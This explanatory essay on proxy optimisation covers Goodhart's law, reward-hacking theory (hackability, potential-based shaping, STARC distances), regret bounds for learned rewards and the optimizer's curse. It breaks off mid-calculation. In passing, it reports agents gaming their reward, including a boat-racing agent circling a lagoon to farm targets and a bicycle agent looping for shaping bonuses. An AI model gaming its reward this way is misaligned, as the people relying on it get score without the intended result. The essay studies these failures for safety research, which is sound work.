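# Proxy optimisation: what a high score shows about optimality and safety

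## What is inferred from a high score

Proxy optimisation means choosing an action by maximising a measurable score that stands in for what the chooser wants. Schools use exam results as a stand-in for learning, and central banks have targeted growth of the money supply to control inflation. The declared score is the quantity that the optimiser maximises. The intended objective is what the people who set the score want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy is a declared score used in place of an intended objective from which it may differ. When a search finds an action with a very high score, people tend to conclude that the action is the best one available, that it is safe, and that it will work as well elsewhere. The score alone supports none of these conclusions, as a small invented example shows.

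A hospital buys a robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards, and its engineers have the robot choose among four routes by deliveries per hour. On route C, the robot blocks an emergency door for part of each trip. If asked, the hospital would say this is as bad as losing 6 deliveries an hour. Route D crosses a sterile corridor, which the hospital forbids, but nobody told the engineers.

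| Route | Deliveries per hour (declared score) | Worth to the hospital | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| C | 13 | 13 − 6 = 7 | Yes, at a cost |
| D | 15 | Ruled out | No |

Route D scores at least as high as every other route, so it is proxy-optimal. Route B is the best admissible route, meaning the best of those that meet every limit on acceptable action, stated or unstated. The emergency door and the sterile corridor are different kinds of omission. Blocking the door makes a route worth less, but enough extra deliveries would outweigh that. For example, if route C managed 19 deliveries an hour, it would be worth 13 and would beat B. No number of deliveries would make a route through the sterile corridor admissible.

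Now suppose building work closes C and D. The unchanged score still leaves out doors and corridors, but it ranks B above A, and B is the right answer. So whether a proxy misleads depends on the available options as well as on the proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal test of whether optimising one quantity can damage another. The test always refers to a stated set of options, and a proxy that passes on a small set may fail on a larger one.

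### Four claims and five premises

"Route D came out on top" can mean four things that are easily confused: that D maximises the score, that D is the best route for the hospital's purposes, that D is safe, and that D will do as well in another hospital. In the example, the first claim is true, the second and third are false, and there is no evidence about the fourth. Inferring the other three from the first requires five premises.

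The search premise is that the chosen action is the maximum, not just the best one found. The robot's software can try all four routes, but nobody can try every setting of a large neural network. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on numerical rewards) often settles on behaviour that scores well below the maximum. A later, better search may therefore suddenly change what the system does. They cite a simulated running robot that began cartwheeling and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. The result can still be good when the search premise fails. A courier that tried A and B and then stopped would have settled on the right route.

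Prediction is the premise that the consequences scored are the ones that will occur. The figure of 15 for route D might come from a floor plan and an assumed walking speed. If queues at the lift hold the robot to 11, the software has scored consequences that do not occur.

The ranking premise is that every action that maximises the score also maximises the intended objective. The score can misorder two routes too poor to be chosen, or be twice the true value throughout, without breaking this premise. Route C breaks it even when D is unavailable, because C scores 13 and B scores 12, while the hospital values C at 7 and B at 12.

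Under the constraint premise, every limit on acceptable action is already in the score or in the menu. Engineers who know about the sterile corridor can put the limit in the menu by deleting route D. They can also put it in the score as a penalty, but a deduction of only 2 would leave D at 13, still ahead of B.

Transfer is the premise that the conditions of use match the conditions of scoring. The timings may be accurate for a quiet week in August but useless in January, when the hospital is so full that beds line the corridors. Transfer is separate from prediction because a forecast can be right about the conditions it covers even if those conditions later change.

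The four claims rest on different premises. The claim that an action maximises the score as calculated requires only search, while the claim that it will really earn more than the alternatives also requires prediction. The claim that it is best for the intended objective requires search, prediction and ranking, and also constraint if "best" means best among the acceptable actions, as it nearly always does. Safety, in the narrow sense of breaking no limit, requires constraint and prediction. If the limits are in the menu, safety does not require search or ranking. Route A, for example, is the slowest of the four but breaks no limit. If the limits are in the score as penalties, someone still has to check that the winning action did not incur a penalty. Any claim about another hospital, or about next January in this one, also requires transfer.

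The five premises together are enough for all four conclusions, but an action can be best and safe without them. For example, choosing by a poor score sometimes gives the best action by luck. A failed premise therefore removes the reason for believing the conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

People who train machine-learning systems often take several of these premises for granted at once. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training a model on an objective yields a model that optimises that objective. The paper divides the gap between the trained model and one that does optimise the objective into three errors. Approximation error arises because the chosen family of models may not contain the ideal one, and optimisation error because the training algorithm stops before it reaches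 the best member of that family. Both are, roughly, failures of search. Estimation error arises because the training data are a finite sample of the situations the model will meet, which bears on prediction and transfer. The paper treats a badly chosen objective separately, as misspecification, which belongs under ranking.

They argue that all three errors are in practice above zero, so the assumption is almost surely false. This is hard to dispute as a claim about exact optimality. However, they wrongly assume that no error can be negative when measured on the real distribution of situations. Optimisation error can be, because the model that fits the sample best is not always the one that does best in the world. A training run that stops early can therefore produce a better model than one that runs to completion, as in the example of the courier that gave up after two routes. The size of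 the shortfall also matters. Few people who use a trained model need it to be exactly optimal, and a small shortfall may do them very little harm.

### States, policies and returns

The courier makes one choice and keeps to it, but much of the technical work on proxies deals with sequences of choices and uses terms from reinforcement learning. A state is a description of the situation at one moment. A reward is a declared score given at each step. A policy is a rule that fixes what to do in each state; Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines it as a function giving the probability of each possible action in each state. The return is the total reward from following a policy over time, usually discounted so that a reward one step later counts for only a fraction of the same reward now.

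Suppose the robot starts at the pharmacy, each delivery earns a reward of 1, and each step of delay halves a reward's weight. Under the ward policy, the robot takes a parcel to the ward in one step, comes back empty in the next, and repeats. The return is 1 + 0 + 1/4 + 0 + 1/16 and so on, which sums to 4/3. Under the desk policy, the robot stays at the pharmacy and hands a parcel to a neighbouring desk at every step. The return is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which sums to 2, so the desk policy is better by the declared reward.

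Visit counts record how often, with the same discounting, a policy takes each action in each state. The ward policy has a count of 4/3 for carrying a parcel from the pharmacy and 2/3 for coming back from the ward. The desk policy has a count of 2 for handing a parcel to the desk, and zero for everything else. To get the expected return, multiply each count by the reward for that action in that state and add up:

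expected return = Σ (reward × visit count), summed over all states and actions.

Skalse and colleagues rely heavily on this linearity. The counts depend on the policy and its surroundings, not on the reward, so anyone who has them can calculate how well the same behaviour would score under a different reward without running the robot again. Suppose the hospital's intended reward is 3 for a ward delivery and 1 for a desk delivery. The ward policy is then worth 3 × 4/3 = 4 and the desk policy 1 × 2 = 2. Regret is the amount by which the chosen policy falls short of the best available one on the intended objective, so a robot that follows the desk policy has a regret of 4 − 2 = 2.

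*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a real training run that produced a policy very similar to the desk policy. In a boat-racing game, the agent circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, instead of finishing the course, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players. According to DeepMind (2020), the reward for hitting targets, which was meant to encourage the agent along the way, changed which policy was optimal.

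### Goodhart's law

The usual name for these problems, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when the authorities rely on it for control. He meant this as "a humorous, throwaway line", based on only limited observation. The best-known wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a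 good measure."

Goodhart compares his remark to the Lucas critique, the argument in economics that people change their behaviour when the rules change, so relationships observed under the old rules are a poor guide to the new ones. He thinks his own version is slightly broader because it also covers the authorities. Once they announce a target, they have a motive to show that they met it and may overlook manipulation that helps them do so.

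*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which the relationship between a measure and a goal can collapse. In the regressional case, choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's error, so the winner's true value tends to fall short of its score. In the extremal case, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. In the causal case, the intervention itself changes the relationship, as when someone builds so many windmills on a site that they slow the wind. In the adversarial case, other agents exploit the measure for their own goals, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

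*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post on an earlier version of the classification, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that the regressional case does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some support, since Goodhart's own explanation of the law and his later work on prediction models are both about people responding to a target. *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies a model trained on clean data and then applied to people who can alter their inputs at a cost. When that cost rises with the square of the alteration, the bias is proportional to the sum of the model's squared weights, so a model with a few large weights is more biased than one that spreads the same total over many small ones.

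The four mechanisms also do not match the five premises one to one. An extremal failure may break the ranking premise, when the available actions come to include strange ones, or the transfer premise, when the surroundings shift. In the case of Route D, the score left out a rule. This case does not fit neatly under any of the four mechanisms, because it involves no noise or rival agent, and the robot's trips do not change how deliveries relate to anything else.

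*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target does not establish that maximising the proxy maximises the target. Suppose a hospital has a hundred ordinary routes, spread evenly between 5 and 12 deliveries an hour and each worth exactly what it scores. It then adds route C, which scores higher than any of them but is worth only 7. The correlation between score and worth across all 101 routes is about 0.96, yet picking the highest score selects C over a route worth 12. Goodhart's law describes only a tendency, however. The same paper notes that not every proxy becomes harmful under optimisation and that stronger optimisation does not always make things worse, because the effect depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, likewise describes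 recent formal work as an attempt to separate the cases where optimising a proxy serves the intended goal from those where it does damage.

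## When the best-scoring action is also the best action

The ranking premise holds when every action that maximises the declared score also maximises the intended objective. A proxy is guaranteed to meet this premise if it ranks all the available policies in the same order as the intended objective. Few proxies do this, so most of the theory concerns weaker conditions and how much an optimiser can lose under each. To isolate the ranking premise, we assume for now that the search always finds the highest-scoring policy and that the forecasts behind the scores are correct.

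### Proxies that give the same order

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the order of the policies stays the same. Adding a fixed amount to every reward also preserves the order if all policies run for the same length of time. For example, in a task that never ends, with a discount of 0.99, an extra 1 at every step adds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 to the return of every policy. But if a robot can end the task early, the extra reward favours policies that take longer, which can change their order.

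Engineers often want to add rewards more selectively, to guide a learner towards a goal that it would take a long time to find by chance. They call this shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that never changes which policy is best. The engineers give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount. Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

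(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After T steps, this leaves −Φ(s₀) + γ^T Φ(s_T), and the discount shrinks the last term towards zero as T grows. The total is therefore −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

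In the hospital courier example, with a discount of 1/2, the ward policy had a return of 4/3 and the desk policy a return of 2. Suppose the engineers try to draw the robot to the ward by giving the ward a potential of 4 and the pharmacy a potential of 0. Each arrival at the ward now adds 1/2 × 4 − 0 = 2 to the reward. Each departure subtracts 4, which counts for half as much because it comes one step later. The two cancel, so the returns are still 4/3 and 2, and the desk policy is still better. If the engineers instead gave a flat bonus of 2 for each arrival, with no penalty for leaving, the ward policy would gain 8/3 from its visit count of 4/3. Its return would then be 4, higher than the desk policy's 2.

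In this case the flat bonus is an improvement because it raises the declared reward for a ward delivery from 1 to 3, which is what the hospital intended. Potential-based shaping cannot correct a bad proxy because it preserves the declared reward's ordering, including any mistakes in it.

Unbalanced bonuses can also do harm. In a bicycle simulator, an agent rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the rewards forever, much as OpenAI's boat did in its lagoon. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in shaping to rewards that do not come from a potential. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or positive rescaling may make the learner prefer a suboptimal policy, unless the engineers know more about the environment.

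Knowing the environment gives designers slightly more freedom in choosing a reward. According to *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), two rewards put all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by some combination of positive rescaling, potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. For example, the hospital could give a reward of 1 for every attempted delivery, or 2 for every delivery where someone answers the door. If someone answers half the time, the two schemes order all policies identically. In a hospital where people answer only a quarter of the time, they might not, so this equivalence does not automatically transfer between environments.

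### Proxies that never reverse a preference

Skalse and colleagues examine a weaker requirement. Write J₁ for a policy's expected return under the intended reward and J₂ for its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is unhackable with respect to an intended objective if the two never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. The proxy may still score two policies equally when one of them is better under the intended objective. A proxy that gives every policy the same score is therefore unhackable with respect to any objective, but it is useless.

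Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward is a list of three numbers, one for each room in that order, and the robot earns the total for the rooms it cleans. Suppose the owner values the rooms equally, at (1, 1, 1), but the proxy omits the kitchen, giving (1, 1, 0). Whenever this proxy ranks one set of rooms above another, the owner values the higher-ranked set at least as much, so this pair of rewards is unhackable. If the proxy also omits the bedroom, giving (1, 0, 0), it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. The owner values the attic at 1 and the other two rooms at a total of 2, so this pair is hackable.

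A proxy can also include every room but ignore how much each one matters. If the intended reward is (1, 1.5, 2) and the proxy counts rooms, with reward (1, 1, 1), there is no reversal, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although together they are worth 2.5 and the kitchen is worth 3.

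Working out what a proxy-optimal robot would do in each case shows that hackability and regret are different things:

| Intended reward | Proxy | Hackable? | What a proxy-optimal robot cleans | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | No | Attic and bedroom, perhaps the kitchen | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | Yes | Attic, perhaps the other rooms | 2 |
| (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | No | All three rooms | 0 |
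| (1, 1.5, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | Yes | All three rooms | 0 |

Unhackability is neither sufficient nor necessary for the ranking premise. The proxy (1, 1, 0) is unhackable, but a robot that skips the kitchen gets the top score while falling 1 short on the intended objective. When the kitchen is worth 3, the room-counting proxy is hackable, and the robot that maximises it still cleans the whole house, which is what the owner wants most. Unhackability does guarantee that the intended objective never falls when the proxy score rises, wherever the search stops.

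That guarantee is hard to obtain once the robot can choose at random. The proxy (1, 1, 0) was unhackable over the eight fixed combinations of rooms. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 on average but is worth 1.9, so the worse policy now has the higher proxy score. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose at random, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent, meaning they put all policies in the same order. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same return.

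The proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Expected return is linear in these coordinates, so policies with the same return lie on a flat surface, with higher returns on one side and lower returns on the other. If a policy gives every action some chance in every state, small changes to its probabilities can move its point a little way in any direction that the environment allows. Each of the two rewards has its own flat surface through this point. If the surfaces cross, they divide the surrounding region into four wedges, and in two of them one return rises while the other falls. Any policy in those two wedges forms a reversed pair with the starting policy. To avoid reversals, the surfaces must coincide and both returns must rise on the same side. Because both returns are linear, two rewards that agree in this way around one point agree everywhere, so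 they are equivalent.

The result holds even among good policies, so reversals are not confined to bad ones. For any tolerance, small enough changes to an optimal policy reduce its return by less than that tolerance. The set of near-optimal policies therefore contains a small region in which policies can be varied in every direction, and the same argument applies there. It also applies to policies that are nearly deterministic. Among policies within 0.1 of the best on the intended objective, a reversal can lower the intended return by at most 0.1, but there is no such limit among policies within 0.1 of the best on the proxy.

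Finite sets of policies behave differently because there are gaps between the points. If the reward is pictured as an arrow and turned gradually until it points the opposite way, no pair of policies can reverse order without first tying, so no pair has reversed at the first tie. The reward at that moment is unhackable with respect to the original one but not equivalent to it. The argument fails if all the policies tie at once. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this happens when the visit counts all lie on one line, a case missed in the original theorem. The visit counts of two policies always lie on a line. If one reward ranks the courier's desk policy above its ward policy, any other reward must keep that ranking, reverse it or give both policies the same return, so no non-trivial pair of rewards can be unhackable without being equivalent.

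The correction is minor, and the theorem still covers the deterministic policies of most finite environments. However, there may be few suitable proxies. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, which could be strictly ordered in 24 ways, but Skalse and colleagues found that only 12 of these orders can arise from a reward. In each of the 12, a new reward could tie either of two pairs of neighbouring policies while keeping the rest of the order, but any reward that ties three policies ties all four.

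### What the hackability theorem leaves open

The theorem shows only that the set of policies contains a pair that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. An optimiser may never move from the better policy in that pair to the worse one, and the loss may be tiny if it does. The policy with the highest proxy score may also be the best one, as it is for the robot that counts rooms. People sometimes wrongly take the theorem to mean that every proxy will be hacked. The paper's abstract encourages a strong reading by stating that two rewards can be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. A smaller problem is that this statement leaves out equivalent rewards, such as a reward and its double, which the theorem allows.

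Experimental results fit this narrower reading. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues, who wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments. Optimising these proxies harmed the true reward in five of nine settings. All nine proxies were presumably hackable in the formal sense, so hackability alone does not predict which proxies will fail.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They describe their definition as arguably too strict and write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Much of the strictness comes from symmetry. A behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value counts against the proxy as much as the opposite, although an optimiser is unlikely to find it. In their example, a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Simple behaviours of this kind worry them more, because a learner might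 pass through them early in training. People would then see good results and come to trust the proxy, only for the results to get worse as training continued. They suggest counting only reversals that lose more true value than some threshold, or weighting each reversal by the chance that training will encounter it. Their results cover only finite environments in which the reward depends on the current step and not on earlier history.

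Even so, they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The second claim does not follow from the first. The room-counting proxy is hackable when the kitchen is worth 3, yet the robot can fully optimise it without loss. For large sets of policies, the theorem rules out a general guarantee that a higher proxy score is never worse. Relying on a proxy that is not equivalent to the intended objective therefore requires a further argument about the policies the optimiser will reach.

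The ranking premise requires only that the action ranked highest by the proxy also rank highest under the intended objective. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the work on shaping by characterising every change to a reward that preserves the set of optimal policies in a given task.

It is easier for a proxy to have the same best action as the true objective than to rank every action the same way, but this agreement is easily lost when the available actions change. Suppose the room-counting robot has enough battery for only two rooms. Every pair of rooms scores 2, so the robot may clean the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, instead of the bedroom and kitchen, worth 4.5.

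Some researchers now use a definition that depends on the policy the proxy selects. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses one from Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a given reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. A proxy that selected the second-best of a million policies would be hackable under the definition of Skalse and colleagues but would normally pass Laidlaw's. Laidlaw's definition is closer to what most users care about, although a proxy can pass and still lead to large regret if the reference policy is poor.

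### A small error on every policy

Most users can tolerate a policy that is slightly worse than the best. Suppose that, for every policy, the proxy return is within e of the intended return. Let p be the policy with the highest proxy return and b the policy that is really best. The regret from choosing p is J₁(b) − J₁(p), which is the sum of three differences:

J₁(b) − J₁(p) = (J₁(b) − J₂(b)) + (J₂(b) − J₂(p)) + (J₂(p) − J₁(p)).

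Let b be the policy with the highest true return and p the policy with the highest proxy return, and suppose every policy's proxy return is within e of its true return. The regret of choosing p is b's true return minus p's true return. Since b's proxy return is no higher than p's, and the proxy is off by at most e on each, the regret is at most 2e. If an imperfect search stops at a policy whose proxy return is up to s below the maximum, b's proxy return exceeds that policy's by at most s, so the regret is at most 2e + s.

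The factor of 2 is unavoidable. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 8, and the proxy understates the better one by 1 and overstates the worse one by 1. Both score 9, so the optimiser may pick the one worth 8, with a regret of 2.

To apply the bound to a sequence of steps, we convert errors in the reward into errors in the return. Suppose the proxy reward is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step and the discount factor is 0.99. The discounted visit counts of any policy add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the return is wrong by at most e = 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the regret is at most 2e = 2. If the search also stops 0.5 short of the highest proxy return, the regret is at most 2.5.

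Whether a regret of 2 is small depends on the alternatives. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can range from 0 to 100, and 2 is only 2 percent of that range. But if all the serious candidates have returns between 60 and 61, the bound doesn't help choose among them.

This bound holds however hard the optimiser searches, unlike a correlation between proxy and target. It allows for errors in the worst possible places, so it also covers random errors, though it may greatly overestimate the regret they cause. It can also overestimate regret when all policies share an error. If the proxy overstates every policy's value by exactly 5, then e is 5 but the regret is zero, because the shared error cancels out. The regret is at most the error on p minus the error on b.

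Errors in forecasts can do far more harm than errors of the same size in the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies transition models, which give the probability of each next state after each action. It shows that, over large sets of policies, an imperfect model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality, unless the model and reality rank all the policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. It then bounds the size of these reversals by adding the model's errors on the two policies, as in the proof of the 2e bound.

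In the paper's worst case, a machine earns 1 per step while it works and nothing once it breaks, and it can't be repaired. One action is safe and the other carries a small risk of a breakdown, but the model swaps the two. If the risk is 1 percent per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, every forecast is wrong by at most one percentage point. The safe action returns 100 and the risky one about 50.3, so a planner that relies on the model loses almost half the available return. A reward error of 0.01 at every step would reduce the return by at most 2. Forecast errors do more damage because they put the machine in the wrong state for all the steps that follow. As a rule of thumb, the size of the reversals they can cause grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), whereas the bound for reward errors grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

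### Measuring the distance between rewards

The 2e bound has a practical weakness, because e can be large even when two rewards are equivalent. Doubling every reward may greatly change the returns without changing how the policies rank. Conversely, a very small reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

*STARC* offers a family of distance measures that avoid both problems. Each measure removes the differences between rewards that come from shaping or from moving reward between outcomes, rescales the rewards to a standard size, and then compares them. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It corresponds to the angle between the two rewards in the space of visit counts. Other work uses this angle to decide when to stop optimising.

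The distance also bounds regret. Suppose one policy replaces another because the proxy ranks it at least as high. The worst loss this can cause, as a share of the range between the best and worst possible returns, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small exactly when the distance is small. EPIC, an earlier measure, gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on loss measured this way.

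In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small, randomly generated environments, one version of the newer distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, against 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, another earlier measure. In larger environments, engineers have to estimate the distance by sampling, which is less reliable. In a simulated reaching task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9, although the true distance is zero. The estimates still ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order, so they can help engineers compare proxies even when they are too unreliable to show that one is good enough. All these measures need both rewards as inputs, so they are useful for testing a method of learning rewards on tasks where the right answer is known, but less useful where nobody has written down the intended objective.

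### A small average error

When developers learn a reward from data, they can rarely bound its error on every policy. They can usually measure its average error on a test sample, but this supports a much weaker conclusion than such a bound would.

Suppose there are 10,000 actions. One is harmful and worth 0, but the proxy scores it 10. The others are worth more than 0 and at most 1, and the proxy scores them correctly. The average error is only 10/10,000 = 0.001, but a maximiser picks the harmful action every time. If the best action is worth 1, the regret is 1, the largest possible.

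Other common checks would probably miss the problem too. Ranking accuracy, in its simplest form, is the share of pairs of actions that the proxy puts in the right order. Here it is 99.98 percent, because the harmful action appears in only 9,999 of about 50 million pairs. A test on 1,000 actions drawn at random has a 90 percent chance of leaving out the harmful one.

The average weights each error by how often it appears in the test data, but the maximiser selects only one action. *STARC* points out more generally that good results on a test set hold only for the distribution the data came from, and that optimising the reward necessarily shifts this distribution. Developers can instead optimise the learned reward and then evaluate the resulting policy by the true one. In the example, checking the winning action would expose the error at once. *STARC* objects that this is usually very expensive,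 and that a bad result could come from either the reward or the optimiser.

The same scoring error can matter more in one training run than in another, because real learners do not maximise the score perfectly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) studies policy gradient, the usual way of training language models on a reward, which adjusts the model in small steps that raise its average reward. In the paper's simplified setting, an output's influence on each step is proportional to the probability that the model already gives it. A wrong score on a very improbable output therefore has a negligible effect for a limited time. This is guaranteed only for outputs below a probability threshold that shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so a harmful output could have a negligible effect in a short run and come to dominate a long one.

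Shang and colleagues also found that some errors in a proxy help. A model can get stuck for an arbitrarily long time on mediocre outputs that it already favours, and a proxy that scores those outputs too low can get it past them. They adjusted ranking accuracy to account for how much harm each error is likely to do. The adjusted measures were usually better at predicting how well language models would perform after training, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

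A guarantee that holds for any learner requires data that cover the actions the learner might choose. Let D(a) be the share of the test data devoted to action a, and let ε be the average error. The error on action a can be at most ε/D(a), because a larger error would by itself push the average above ε. If every action has a share of at least m, no error exceeds ε/m, and by the 2e bound the regret is at most 2ε/m. In the example, m is 1/10,000 and ε is 0.001, so the limit is 20, which is useless because the regret cannot exceed 1. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the developers would have to reduce the average error to 0.000005.

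*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that a sufficiently low average error in a learned reward guarantees low regret. It also proves that for any fixed average error above zero, there are data distributions under which a proxy can achieve that error and still lead to high regret. These results are compatible because the required accuracy depends on the data. Someone who has already chosen the data can work out how small the error must be, but a limit set in advance doesn't guarantee low regret. With a limit of 0.001, for example, an action that makes up one hundred-thousandth of the data could have an error of 100 without exceeding the limit.

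The guarantee does not require the data to cover every action well, because the regret depends only on the errors for the chosen policy and the best one. If neither policy takes any action with probability more than C times its share of the data, the expected error of each is at most Cε, and the regret is at most 2Cε. For a sequence of steps, the same reasoning applies to discounted visits, and the bound is 1/(1 − γ) times as large.

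C depends on the chosen policy, which nobody knows until the optimiser has found it. In the example, the maximiser always chooses an action that makes up a ten-thousandth of the data, so C is 10,000. Developers can limit C in advance by restricting the optimiser to policies with a C of at most 20. The chosen policy's regret relative to the best allowed policy is then at most 2 × 20 × 0.001 = 0.04. But such a policy cannot give any action a probability above 0.2 percent, so it has to spread its choices over at least 500 actions, and many of those may be much worse than the best one.

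## Choosing the highest estimate when estimates contain error

The 2e bound holds even when the errors fall where they do the most harm. Many errors are closer to random, as when a timing is taken on an unusually quiet day. We can treat such a score as the option's true value plus a random error, and ask what happens when someone picks the option with the highest score.

### The optimizer's curse

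Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each error averages zero, so the estimates are unbiased. But the highest of the three is usually too high, and its average error is 0.85. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The effect grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly. The highest estimate averages 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

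Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that if estimates are unbiased and we choose the option with the highest one, that estimate will on average be at least as high as the option's true value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is really best, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds the best option's true value. Because the estimates are unbiased, the excess for the best option averages zero, so the excess for the chosen option averages zero or more.

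The highest estimate is less inflated when the options share the same errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, so the highest estimate is too high by 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5 on average. If the errors are always the same because both estimates use the same floor plan, the highest estimate is right on average. If the errors are always opposite, the highest estimate is always 1 too high.

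An estimate can overstate an option's value without causing a wrong choice. When all three options are worth 0, the overstatement is 0.85, but no choice can be wrong. Suppose instead that they are worth −1, 0 and 1. The highest estimate then averages 1.22, while the chosen option is worth 0.68 on average, so the overstatement is 0.54. The best option is worth 1, so the regret is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. The regret column below is calculated the same way.

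| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overstatement | Chance of picking the best | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | All equally good | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |

The overstatement figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. The original paper gave only 0.22 for a gap of 1 because of an error in the simulation. The original figures match the difference between the winning estimate and the value of the best option, which is the wrong comparison whenever the analyst picks a different option.

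In all three rows, picking the highest estimate is still the best rule for an analyst who knows nothing else about the options. A blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) makes this point about plans that leave some choices until later. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to build a second pharmacy, and would choose between two layouts once it knew how many patients to expect. For each level of demand, it estimates the value of both layouts and picks the one with the higher estimate. If it then averages the winning estimates to value the whole project, the result will tend to be too high, even though each pick was sensible. The overstatement can mislead the hospital when it compares the project with something other than the competing layouts, such as the cost of building or a minimum standard of service.

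### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to be sceptical of every estimate. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a distribution of the values that options of this kind tend to have, and moves each estimate part of the way back towards the prior's mean. If the prior is normal with mean μ and variance τ², and an estimate x has a normal error with variance σ², the corrected value is

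μ + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (x − μ).

The corrected value for an estimate of x is the average true value of options that produce that estimate. If the prior and the error variances are right, the true value of the option with the highest corrected value will, on average, equal that corrected value. The choice depends only on information already used in the corrected values, so learning which option was chosen adds no information about its true value.

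When every estimate has the same prior and the same error variance, the correction shrinks all of them by the same proportion. It removes the overstatement and leaves the order alone. The order can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose courier routes average 8 deliveries an hour with a standard deviation of 2. Engineers time one new route for a week and estimate 11, with a standard error of 1. They time another on a single trip and estimate 13, with a standard error of 4. The corrected values are

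8 + 4/(4 + 1) × 3 = 10.4 and 8 + 4/(4 + 16) × 5 = 9,

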